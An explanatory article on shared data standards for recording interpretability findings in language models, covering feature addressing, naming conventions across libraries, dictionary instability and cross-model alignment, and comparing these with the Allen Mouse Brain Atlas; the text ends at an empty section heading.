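# Shared data standards for recording and exchanging findings about model internals

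## What researchers record inside a model, and what a data standard does

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers take measurements from a model while it runs, break them into parts they can name, and test by experiment whether the parts do what their names suggest. They store the results in files. A shared data standard is an agreement on which facts those files contain, what the facts are called and what they mean, so that people who weren't involved in a finding can load and check it.

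### The Dallas example

Gemma-2-2B is a small language model from Google DeepMind whose weights anyone can download. Given "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continues with "Austin". The text never mentions Texas. A person would reach the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to its capital, but a model might have memorised a similar sentence.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal components for Texas that linked those for Dallas to those for Austin, along with some shortcut reasoning that went from Dallas to Austin directly. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the work on Gemma-2-2B and also found a Texas step. They then turned down the Texas components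 and turned up California components, which they had found by using the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model's most likely next word changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

### From tokens to attribution graphs

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, has a public copy of the example in its *Circuit Tracer*. This copy splits the prompt into eleven tokens: a marker for the beginning of the text, nine words and a colon. Counting from zero, "Dallas" is at position 9 and "is" at position 10. A tokenised prompt is stored as a list of whole numbers, which can't be interpreted without the vocabulary of the model that uses them.

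The tokens pass through a stack of layers, 26 of them in Gemma-2-2B. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the rule, which in words (and without the normalisation steps) comes to this:

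stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Researchers can record a layer's weights, which are arrays of numbers that stay fixed after training, and the layer's number, which is part of how they specify the location of nearly every finding.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position while it processes an input. In the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, each list has 2,304 numbers. Researchers store activations as arrays with one axis for the token position, one for the layer and one for the numbers in each list.

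Researchers can find out what activations contain by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from them. For the Dallas example, a researcher might collect activations at one layer from sentences about many states, label those that concern Texas, and train the probe to distinguish them from the rest. Success would show that the information is present at that layer, though the model might not use it. The researcher can then record the probe's few weights, the labeled examples and an accuracy score.

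Probes require the researcher to name the concept beforehand. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), contrast them with sparse autoencoders, which bring up concepts that nobody specified. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, its dictionary. It works in two steps. From an activation h it computes a longer list of numbers z, and from z it rebuilds an approximation h′:

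z = f(Wh + b)

h′ = Dz + c

Here W, b, D and c are learned arrays, and f is a function whose output is never negative. Training moves h′ towards h while keeping almost every entry of z at zero. Hanna and colleagues report that z is usually at least 32 times as long as h, though a widely used dictionary for Gemma-2-2B is smaller, with 16,384 entries per layer. The resulting data are the four arrays and a configuration that records the model, the layer and the training text.

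A feature is one direction in a dictionary, and the matching entry of z gives its strength on a particular token. Barez and colleagues define a feature more broadly, as any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. Lindsey and colleagues concede that their own notion is still "fuzzy". A stored feature consists of its number in the dictionary, its direction, the passages of text on which it was strongest, and a few statistics.

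A feature label is a short text stating what the feature responds to. To write one, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and often also the output tokens that the feature makes more likely. Different methods can produce different labels. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives two machine-written labels for feature 5943 in layer 21, part of the Dallas graph. The label from an older method was a mix of locations, political words and code. The label from a newer method, which also shows the labelling model the promoted tokens, was "cities". Hanna and colleagues filed the same feature under capital cities. A label is more useful if its author or method is recorded with it.

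A transcoder uses sparse features, as a sparse autoencoder does, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. A per-layer transcoder does this for one layer, while a cross-layer transcoder also predicts contributions to the MLP outputs of later layers. A transcoder's stored arrays resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, but its configuration must specify the places it writes to as well as the place it reads from.

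Researchers test the descriptions these tools produce by intervening, which means changing activations on purpose and watching the output. In the circuit-tracer library, an intervention consists of four values. For example, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 in layer 8 at position 3 to a strength of 5.0. For the Dallas swap, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features at the "Dallas" position by −4 and raised the California features to ten times their original strength, changing only layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 0.303. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, suppressed the Texas step without substituting another state, and the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin considers this strong evidence for the two-step account, but not proof.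 An intervention produces a list of changes and the output probabilities before and after them.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that, according to the researcher, produces a behaviour. In the Dallas case, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". A record of a circuit lists the components and connections, often with a score for how well they reproduce the behaviour on their own.

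An attribution graph is a common starting point for such a claim. For one prompt, the software replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders, holds the attention patterns fixed, and calculates the direct effect of each active feature on later features and on the candidate next tokens. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. The researcher prunes the weak parts and groups similar features into supernodes. The Texas supernode in the public graph has six features, in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20, all at the position of "Dallas". Because the graph traces a single run, it can show how the model got from Dallas to Austin but not how the model stores capitals in general. The process produces a square table of weights and, after pruning, a file of nodes, links, labels and groups.

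### The layers of a data standard

FAIRsharing, a public registry of research standards and databases, distinguishes formats, vocabularies, reporting guidelines and identifier schemes in its *Registry Type* classification. Well-known examples of standards in neuroscience and genetics include the Allen Brain Atlas, which maps places in the brain; Neurodata Without Borders, which defines a file format for recordings; and the Gene Ontology, which provides terms for what genes do.

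The lowest layer is the file format, which specifies how a program turns stored bytes back into numbers and text. Researchers often share weights in SafeTensors, a format for large arrays. JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values, suits labels and graphs.

A schema specifies which fields a record contains, a choice the format leaves open. A schema for interventions might require whole numbers for the layer, position and feature, and a new value that may be a decimal. JSON Schema is a language for writing such rules.

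Identifiers ensure that a name refers to only one thing. FAIRsharing prefers identifiers that are globally unique, that persist, and that lead to the thing itself when someone looks them up. "Layer 20, feature 15589", one of the six Texas features, is not globally unique. On the page of the *circuit-tracer* package, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) list three sets of transcoders for Gemma-2-2B: one per-layer set and two cross-layer sets with 426,000 and 2.5 million features. If the cross-layer sets divide their features evenly among the 26 layers, each of the three sets has a feature 15589 in layer 20, and these features need not have related meanings.

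A controlled vocabulary is a fixed, maintained list of terms that everyone must choose from when describing something. With one, laboratories that now write "ablation" and "knockout" for the same thing would have to use a single term, and a feature that responds to the state of Texas would get a different term from one that responds to Texan law.

A minimum information standard lists the facts that a report must contain for others to interpret and check the result, but does not prescribe how to store them. The Research Data Alliance's *The FAIRsharing Registry and Recommendations* describes these facts as the "necessary and sufficient information" for understanding a digital object. Such facts are easily left unclear, as in the Dallas experiment. Hanna and colleagues discuss the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but the chart with the 0.441 carries the heading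 "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". They name the cross-layer set of 2.5 million features, whereas Neuronpedia lists the public graph under a per-layer set with 16,384 features a layer. Anyone who wants to reproduce the numbers has to guess which prompt and which set to load. Required fields for the prompt and the feature set would have made the researchers specify both.

A validator is a program that compares a file with a schema and accepts or rejects it. Neuronpedia's validator for attribution graph files points out errors and missing fields. According to the JSON Schema documentation, a schema captures structure, and a complex format will probably need a second check on meaning, written in an ordinary programming language. For example, a schema can require the position to be a whole number, but a program has to load the model's vocabulary to check whether position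 9 holds "Dallas".

The last of these is the repository, which accepts, stores and distributes files. FAIRsharing distinguishes it from a knowledgebase, which combines material from several sources and is often curated by hand. Neuronpedia is the closest thing interpretability has to a shared repository. It holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Fudan University and others, and users can search 50 million features and other vectors.

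### Agreement at one layer, confusion at the next

Suppose two laboratories each record the Texas step in JSON. One stores the location as "blocks.17.hook_resid_post" under "Hook Name", and the other stores it as "layer_17" under "Hook Point". Each laboratory's program can open the other's file without an error, but it won't find the field it needs. Neuronpedia uses all of these names. One Texas feature page refers to layer 17 in both forms and also in the dictionary name "17-gemmascope-res-16k". That page has the heading "Hook Name", while an older page for a different dictionary has "Hook Point" instead and writes the number type "float32" as "torch.float32".

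Even if both laboratories use the same schema and spelling, a "Texas feature" in Gemma-2-2B could refer to any of at least three features on Neuronpedia. These features come from the same family of sparse autoencoders, and the same language model labelled them using the same method.

| Layer | Feature number | Label | Share of tokens on which it is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14776 | references to Texas and related institutions or entities | 0.078% |
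| 13 | 8454 | references to Texas law and associated legal terms | 0.429% |
| 17 | 8460 | references to the state of Texas and its related institutions | 0.487% |

All three features promote the token "Texas" more strongly than any other, so a text search returns all of them. Yet the feature in layer 13 has a label about law, and the one in layer 5 is active about a sixth as often as the one in layer 17. If one laboratory suppresses feature 8460 and the model stops answering "Austin", while the other suppresses feature 8454 and the model still gives that answer, their files will appear to contradict each other even though they ran different experiments. A validator would pass both files because every field is present and correctly spelled.

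### Who would use shared records

Researchers who compare results need to know whether two groups have found the same thing. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, the non-profit EleutherAI and the company Goodfire have each written their own attribution-graph software. To compare graphs made with different software, a researcher needs the exact prompt, the dictionary and the pruning settings. Settings differ even within one library. The example code in the circuit-tracer paper prunes links at a threshold of 0.95, while the package's default is 0.98. Saved groupings and labels would also spare researchers a lot of work. According to *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, which takes the figure from a Neuronpedia podcast, an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse the graph of one prompt.

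Developers want to build on a finding without contacting whoever made it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, generates its diagrams, side-by-side comparisons and reports from one stored circuit object, which works only if the object's fields keep their names and meanings. Similarly, a user adding new transcoders to circuit-tracer must upload the weights, a configuration file listing where the transcoders read from and write to, and the examples that activate each feature most strongly, in Neuronpedia's format. The weights are hard to use without the configuration file because the arrays do not contain information about which layer they belong to.

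Auditors have to judge claims about models they did not study themselves. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation on how those systems reach decisions, and Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether circuits could supply it. Mahale varied seven analytic choices, taking every option from a published implementation, and tested them on the small model GPT-2 with one task, identifying which person in a sentence receives an object. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a claim, and 73.2% of pairs disagreed about the resulting statement. The median overlap between two circuits (shared parts divided by all parts in either) was 4%. Results from one small model and one task cannot establish how large the problem is elsewhere, but an auditor who receives a circuit without its settings cannot tell whether another defensible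 choice would have reversed the claim.

The auditor also needs the evidence. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for circuit claims and a tool that uses a language model to check a written explanation for explicit evidence on each point. If the record also held the interventions and output probabilities in separate fields, an auditor could rerun the Texas and California swap and compare the numbers.

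## Naming the place in a model where something was found

To rerun the Texas and California swap, an auditor has to load the same model and change the same features in the same place. Neuronpedia lists the Texas feature as feature 8460 in layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. A full address for a measurement of its strength at the word "Dallas" has six parts.

| Part | Value in the example | Result of an error |
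|---|---|---|
| Model version | google/gemma-2-2b, at one exact saved state | The software loads different weights |
| Layer | 17, counting from 0 | The auditor reads a neighbouring layer |
| Component | Residual stream after the layer | The auditor reads the attention or MLP output |
| Token position | 9, counting the beginning marker as 0 | The auditor reads another word |
| Dictionary | 17-gemmascope-res-16k | The feature number leads to an unrelated direction |
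| Feature number | 8460 | The auditor changes another feature |

Some findings need fewer parts to name their location. For example, a claim about what a feature responds to in general doesn't need a token position, nor does a claim about a whole MLP need a dictionary.

A word's token position can change between programs and models. If the software leaves out the beginning marker, "Dallas" moves from position 9 to position 8, and another model may split the sentence into different tokens. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) had to align the tokens of four language models that split text differently. Their program goes through the token sequences in parallel, extending whichever stretch has the shortest text, until all the stretches decode to the same text. It then takes each model's activation at the last token of its stretch. A record that stored the characters a token covers,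 as well as its position, would make this kind of alignment easier.

### Several names for one activation

Most open-weight models run in Transformers, a software library from the company Hugging Face. Researchers usually reach the activations through a second library, and each library has its own names for them. The table gives the names for the residual stream after layer i of GPT-2.

| Library | Name |
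|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers | the output of `transformer.h[i]` |
| NNsight | `model.transformer.h[i].output` |
| TransformerLens, older style | `blocks.i.hook_resid_post` |
| TransformerLens 3.0 | `blocks.i.hook_out` |
| nnterp | `model.layers_output[i]` |

Hugging Face's names vary with the architecture. The layers are under "model.transformer.h" in GPT-2 but under "model.model.layers" in Meta's Llama models. NNsight runs the Hugging Face code unchanged, so it uses the same names. TransformerLens originally rewrote each architecture from scratch, which gave every model the same names. This required manual work for each new architecture and sometimes introduced small numerical differences from the original.

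The names in TransformerLens have since changed. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* lists the older names beside those of version 3.0, which loads Hugging Face models through a "bridge". The older names still work as aliases, but the values they refer to can differ. Earlier versions adjusted a model's weights on loading, for example by merging the scaling step of each normalisation into the weights next to it. These adjustments change the model's activations but not its predictions. According to TransformerLens, the bridge keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the old processing. An activation strength saved under an older version may therefore fail to reproduce in version 3.0, with no error message. The record needs the library's version and its weight-processing setting as well as the name.

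A single place can also have two layer numbers. The residual stream after layer 19 is the residual stream before layer 20, so "blocks.19.hook_resid_post" and "blocks.20.hook_resid_pre" refer to the same activations. A record that contains only "layer 20, residual stream" could mean the stream before or after layer 20.

### How nnterp standardises the names

*nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a thin wrapper around NNsight that gives the parts of Hugging Face models common names without rewriting the models. For each architecture, nnterp has a list of old names and their replacements, which it passes to NNsight's renaming function. In GPT-2, "h" becomes "layers", "attn" becomes "self_attn" and "transformer.ln_f", the final normalisation, becomes "ln_final". In Llama, "model.layers" becomes "layers". Every model ends up with the same outline, with an embedding, a numbered series of layers that each contain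 "self_attn" and "mlp", a final normalisation and an output head. The original names still work, and researchers can write a renaming list for a model that nnterp does not recognise.

Common names don't help if the layers they refer to return different kinds of data. Some Hugging Face layers return an array of activations, while others return a tuple, a bundle whose first item is that array. In version 4.54 of Transformers, Llama and Qwen layers switched from tuples to arrays. After that, code that took the first item got the activations for the first text in a batch instead of the whole array. According to Dumas, the switch caused silent bugs in many experiments. The nnterp name "layers_output" always returns the array.

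When a researcher loads a model, nnterp runs four checks:

- The outputs of the model's parts have the expected shapes.
- Attention probabilities sum to 1.
- Interventions affect the output.
- Skipping layers preserves causality.

These checks caught the change in version 4.54 on the first day. Dumas describes them as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs.

Dumas gives two figures for nnterp's coverage, 16 architecture families (with more than 50 model variants) and 21 families. The appendix lists 26 working model classes, four of which have unfinished support for attention probabilities. In 2025, nnterp still left standard access to some places, including the intermediate activations inside an MLP, to future work, so a record of a finding there would have to use the Hugging Face name.

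### Neuronpedia's identifiers

Neuronpedia identifies a feature by a model, a source and an index. The Texas feature is gemma-2-2b/17-gemmascope-res-16k/8460. The source is the dictionary's name, which starts with the layer number. Here "gemmascope" refers to Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders, "res" to the residual stream and "16k" to the number of features. Another source, "6-res-jb", ends with the initials of researcher Joseph Bloom. The only firm rule is that the name starts with the layer number, so a program can't safely work out the component from it. The index is text, although so far it has always been a whole number.

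The three parts are short enough for a web address, but they omit the exact model version and the token position. They can also omit properties of the dictionary. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) specifies its two Gemma Scope dictionaries by size and by the average number of features active at once (71 and 114), but the source name contains only the size.

Attribution graphs use another scheme. If a graph relies on Neuronpedia's own feature pages, Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* requires the author to combine the layer L and the feature number i into one integer by Cantor pairing, a formula that assigns a different whole number to every pair:

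n = (L + i)(L + i + 1) / 2 + i

For layer 3 and feature 5, this gives 8 × 9 / 2 + 5 = 41. The order matters, because layer 5 and feature 3 give 39. To unpack 41, a program finds the largest whole number w for which w(w + 1)/2 is at most 41. That is 8, because 8 × 9 / 2 is 36 and 9 × 10 / 2 is 45. The feature number is 41 − 36 = 5, and the layer is 8 − 5 = 3. Feature 15589 in layer 20, from the Dallas graph, becomes 121,843,834.

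The schema accepts any integer, and authors who host their own feature pages do not have to use the formula, so the same field can hold a packed number in one file and an ordinary one in another. The schema's sample node, "0_253_1", has the feature value 253, whereas Cantor pairing would turn layer 0 and feature 253 into 32,384. A program that reads the number under the wrong convention will look up a feature unrelated to the graph. A required field naming the convention would prevent this.

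### Which weights the model name refers to

Neuronpedia's graph files identify the model only by a name such as "gemma-2-2b", which does not specify a particular set of weights. Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, where every saved state has a commit hash, a 40-character string that Git computes from the files and their history. Saving a changed file therefore creates a new hash. Loading a model by name alone fetches the latest state, which may not be the one in the record, so a researcher needs the hash to fetch the same files every time.

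Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, changes the weights but usually not the architecture. Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version have the same layers and component names, so an address for one is also valid in the other. The Texas direction may still represent Texas in the tuned model, but someone has to test that. A record for a fine-tuned model should give the hash of that model and the hash of the model it was tuned from.

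The address should also include the number format. Quantisation stores weights in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The rounding shifts every activation slightly, and a feature that was barely active may switch off. Some architectures amplify small errors. For example, a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and a tiny difference can change which ones. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that one such model, Mixtral, gave different output scores from the standard implementation when tested at half precision (16 bits). The absolute error had a standard deviation of about 0.002, which is higher than normal.

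Hosted models are the hardest case because outsiders cannot compute a hash of their weights. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, runs on servers that Anthropic controls. If a provider replaces the weights behind a name without announcing it, old addresses still look valid but refer to a model that no longer exists. Dated version names reduce this risk, but an auditor has to trust the provider not to change the weights behind them. The provider could publish a hash of each version's weights, which would let an auditor with inside access confirm that a record matches a model.

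### The same feature number in another dictionary

Even with the right weights, a feature number identifies a feature only within one dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling a sparse autoencoder's features changes their numbers but not what the autoencoder computes. A conversion table would solve the problem if dictionaries differed only in their numbering.

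To find out, Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values of the weights. Paulo and Belrose then compared features by cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

This is 1 if the directions a and b are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Picking the nearest neighbour for each feature can assign two features to the same partner, so they used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has similarities of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.2 with B2. B1 is the nearest neighbour of both. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65, because the alternative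 totals only 1.1.

They ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions, which detect a feature, and once on the decoder directions, which write it back. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this criterion, and only 30% did for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features. After training seven more autoencoders on the Pythia data, they found that about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

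Many of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. The algorithm paired it with a feature whose label was about characters inside longer words. Barez and colleagues conclude that often fewer than half of features survive a change of seed, although broader clusters of meaning may be more stable. They recommend that researchers report stability across seeds.

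Dictionary size also affects which features are found. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight sparse autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. For each feature in a larger dictionary, they looked for the most similar direction in a smaller one. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 (43%) had no match with a similarity above 0.7 in the dictionary of 768. To check that these features were new, they inserted features from the larger dictionary into the smaller one, one at a time. Features without a match mostly reduced the reconstruction error, while features with a close match mostly increased it, because they added the same information a second time. One of the new features responded to "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had similarities of around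 0.3.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) give the missing share as about a third. That figure probably comes from an earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, in which Bussmann and Leask report 35%, although they also count 657 features for this pair.

Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size and found a match for 94% of features, far more than Paulo and Belrose found in Pythia. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies with high overlap used smaller dictionaries and an older type of sparse autoencoder. In their own tests, overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and it was lower for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, than for the older type. The extent of the instability therefore depends on how people train their dictionaries.

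### Matching features and storing directions

Matching features across dictionaries lets each laboratory keep its own. A record could list a feature's likely counterparts in other dictionaries and their similarities, and researchers could copy labels between close matches. However, features without a match are left out, and one-to-one pairing cannot represent a feature that splits into several. Leask and colleagues found that a feature for Albert Einstein in a large GPT-2 dictionary breaks down into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. When they swap features between dictionaries, they link every pair whose similarity is above the threshold and treat each connected group as a unit. This preserves splits, but feature 8460 no longer has a single counterpart.

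Researchers also choose the threshold, so two groups could disagree on whether the same pair matches. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma Scope. Matches within Gemma Scope also need careful interpretation. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used one random seed for the whole collection, which could make its dictionaries look more alike than independent ones would.

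A simpler remedy is to store the direction itself, so that anyone with the right weights can repeat an intervention even if the dictionary has disappeared or its owner has renumbered the features. Neuronpedia's software library lets users upload a vector with a label, a model name, a layer number, a hook name and a default strength. Its example is a "dinosaurs" direction for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. A direction in that model has 2,304 numbers, which take up about nine kilobytes at 32 bits each.

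Measuring when a feature is active requires the encoder direction and its bias as well as the decoder direction, and some types of sparse autoencoder also require a threshold. If the autoencoder keeps only the strongest features on each token, activity also depends on the other features, so the record still needs a link to the full dictionary. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder has a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to. Feature 15589 in layer 20 of such a transcoder for Gemma-2-2B would have six, for layers 20 to 25.

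### A reference dictionary for everyone

Researchers could also agree on one public dictionary for each model and layer and never change it. Feature numbers would then stay valid, and labels and experiments on the same feature would accumulate in one place. Gemma Scope already serves this purpose informally for Gemma-2-2B. The agreement would require no computing, but it would make the arbitrary results of one training run permanent. A different seed would have produced other meaningful features, and a larger dictionary would have contained information that the agreed one lacks. Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, which is impossible with a single dictionary. Findings outside the agreed dictionary would have to be identified another way, such as by a stored direction.

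A reference dictionary also covers only one model. Atlas-Alignment tries to extend one to others, in the way that the Allen common coordinate framework lets neuroscientists place data from many mouse brains in one space. Puri and colleagues use a labelled Gemma Scope dictionary from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B as their "Concept Atlas". The method has four steps:

1. They run the same 500,000 passages through Gemma-2-2B and the new model, and keep each feature's or neuron's highest activation on each passage.
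2. They compute a matrix that translates between the two sets of activations. The best of the five methods they tried, orthogonal Procrustes, allows only rotations and reflections.
3. They select a concept in the atlas, such as chess, and translate it into a direction in the new model.
4. They use the direction to find the neurons closest to the concept, or to steer the model's output.

In a test on 454 neurons in one layer of an instruction-tuned Llama model, the correct neuron usually ranked first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97 (1 means the correct neuron always ranks first). Translating atlas features directly was less exact. Puri and colleagues ranked passages by how well they fitted a feature, once in the atlas and once after translation. Average precision, which is higher when the right passages are near the top, was between 0.36 and 0.49 for the models in their main comparison,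 against 0.046 for a random order. The translated labels are good enough for searching, but the method misses features of the new model that have no equivalent in the atlas. Keeping only the highest activation per passage also discards the token position.

Ognev and colleagues train SharedSAE with one list of features for four models of about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. For each stretch of text, the four encoders score every feature, the program puts the scores on a common scale and adds them up, and the 128 features with the highest totals become active in all four models. In half of the training steps, the selection uses only the scores from one randomly chosen model, so that SharedSAE can later work with a single model. To add a new model, the researchers freeze the existing parts and train only the new model's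 encoder, decoder and their biases.

The shared dictionary retained 96.6% of the explained variance that separate dictionaries achieved. An instruction-tuned Llama model, added after the freeze, did as well with it as with a dictionary of its own, so old feature numbers can remain useful after fine-tuning if someone trains the new encoder and decoder. Labels mostly carried over too. In one check, a single label fitted all four models for 88 of 90 selected features. The effects of features agreed less well, with an average correlation of 0.48 between models. A shared Texas feature might respond to the same passages in two models, but suppressing it could remove "Austin" from the answer in only one. Ognev and colleagues tested only small models, mostly on English text. They read the activations about 85% of the way through each model, and reconstruction results across models differed when they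 applied the same recipe at mid depth.

In SharedSAE, the number 500 refers to the same feature in every model, but that feature has a different direction in each. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that earlier methods of this kind align only the index numbers and leave the concepts in each model's own space. Their method first projects the activations of all models into a space of the same size. A single encoder then feeds one shared dictionary of directions and a private dictionary for each model. In tests on three image models, the shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. One direction can thus stand for a concept in several models, but the shared dictionary leaves out much of the detail. Zhu and Luo did not test language models.

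## The Allen Brain Atlas: a shared map of a brain

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they compare mouse brains. The brains vary in size and shape, so cells two millimetres from the front of two different brains may lie in different regions. The Allen Institute for Brain Science, a non-profit in Seattle, first mapped where each gene is active in the mouse brain. It then built a three-dimensional reference brain on which any laboratory can place its data.

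### Mapping 20,000 genes

Nearly all the cells in a mouse carry the same genes, but each cell uses only some of them. *Genome-wide atlas of gene expression in the adult mouse brain* (Lein, Hawrylycz and colleagues, 2007) describes how the Institute mapped where about 20,000 genes are active, using a technique called in situ hybridisation. A researcher treats a thin slice of brain with a probe that sticks to the messenger RNA of one gene, and a chemical reaction then colours the cells in which that gene is active.

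Each slice shows one gene, so the Institute needed many brains for the full set and kept them as similar as it could. It used only male mice of one inbred strain, C57BL/6J, at 56 days old, and collected the brains between three and six hours after the lights came on. For each gene, staff stained slices 0.025 mm thick at intervals of 0.2 mm, and an automated system photographed them. Software then aligned the images with a reference brain and laid a three-dimensional grid over them. Lein and colleagues write that they could treat the brain as a "highly reproducible" array of tissue because inbred mice differ so little.

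With every gene on one grid, researchers can compare genes from different animals. For example, Lein and colleagues took three genes known to be active in oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibres, and searched the grid for genes with a similar pattern. They found many other genes that are especially active in the same cells. But a search for genes specific to one region missed Agrp, a well-known marker of the hypothalamus, because artefacts interfered with alignment or stain detection.

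### One reference brain from 1,675 mice

The Institute now places its mouse data in the Allen Mouse Brain Common Coordinate Framework (CCF), which has two separable parts. The template is a three-dimensional image of an average brain, made of small cubes called voxels. The annotation assigns each voxel to a brain structure. *The Allen Mouse Brain Common Coordinate Framework* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) describes three versions of the CCF.

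| Version | Voxel width | Labelled structures | First use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 µm | about 200, in one hemisphere | gene activity |
| 2 | 100 µm | 860 | connections between regions |
| 3 | 10 µm | 658 | combining many kinds of data |

The images for the third version came from a microscope that photographs the exposed surface of a brain, cuts off a 100 µm slice and photographs the next surface, 140 times per brain. Wang and colleagues used 1,675 young adult brains and mirrored each hemisphere, which gave them 3,350 sets of images. In each round, a program warped every set to fit the current template and averaged the results into a new image. It then calculated the average warp and applied the reverse to the new image, which moved the template towards the average shape. The program stopped when the average warp was small and stable.

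Each brain had images only every 100 µm, but the first cut fell at a slightly different depth in each one, so together they covered every 10 µm. Averaging also made details such as the whisker barrels, clusters of cells that each receive signals from one whisker, much clearer in the template than in any one brain.

Neuroanatomists drew the borders by hand. For each structure, they reviewed earlier atlases, the template and five kinds of reference data: mice with fluorescent cell types, tracings of nerve fibres, antibody stains, general cell stains and the gene activity images. They outlined the structure on regularly spaced slices in three directions. Illustrators filled in and smoothed the shape, and the anatomists checked it. They then removed gaps and overlaps between neighbouring structures until every voxel had exactly one label. If a voxel between two small regions did not clearly belong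 to either, they gave it the label of the larger region around it, such as "Hypothalamus".

The outer sheet of the brain, the isocortex, needed another method because it is curved. Wang and colleagues solved Laplace's equation between its outer and inner surfaces:

∇²φ = 0

The solution φ has one fixed value on each surface and changes smoothly between them. From any point on the outer surface, the path of steepest descent curves to the inner one. The anatomists drew the borders of 43 areas on the surface and extended them inwards along these paths. They checked the paths against neurons whose long branches run up through the sheet, and the directions agreed.

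### Placing a new brain on the map

Registration is the process of fitting a new brain to the template. In the Institute's procedure, a program takes these steps:

1. It roughly matches the position and spread of the new image to those of the template.
2. It rotates and shifts the brain without changing its shape.
3. It applies an affine transformation, x′ = Ax + t, which can also stretch and shear the brain. A is a 3 × 3 matrix and t has three entries, so there are 12 numbers to find.
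4. It places a regular grid of control points over the brain and moves them until local details match, first with a coarse grid and then with finer ones.
5. It combines the moves into a deformation field, which gives the matching template position for every point in the new brain.

The program scores the first three steps by mutual information, a measure of how well brightness in one image predicts brightness in the other, and the fourth by the correlation between the images. A researcher can then look up the label of the voxel that a cell maps to. Researchers can also apply the deformation field in reverse to draw the atlas borders on their original images. They have to measure distances and volumes on the originals, because warping changes both.

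### From places to cell types

Newer atlases also classify cells by type. *Solving the mysteries of bioscience*, by Cama, Burns and colleagues, reports that the Institute's atlas of the whole mouse brain covers over 32 million cells and more than 5,300 cell types. Researchers have since released maps of cells in the developing brains of mice, humans and other primates, according to The Scientist's *A New Cell Atlas Helps Researchers Navigate the Developing Brain*.

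Cell types are harder to name consistently than places in the brain. Researchers usually define a type by grouping cells with similar gene activity, and new data or different settings can change the groups. In 2020 a team led by Allen Institute researchers proposed a common cell type nomenclature, which gives every classification, and every group of cells within it, its own identifier. Readable names go in separate fields, one of which holds a name shared by matching groups in different classifications. Because each group has its own identifier, two laboratories can use the same name without accidentally merging their groups. Someone still has to compare the cells to decide whether the groups match.

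### What the atlas made possible

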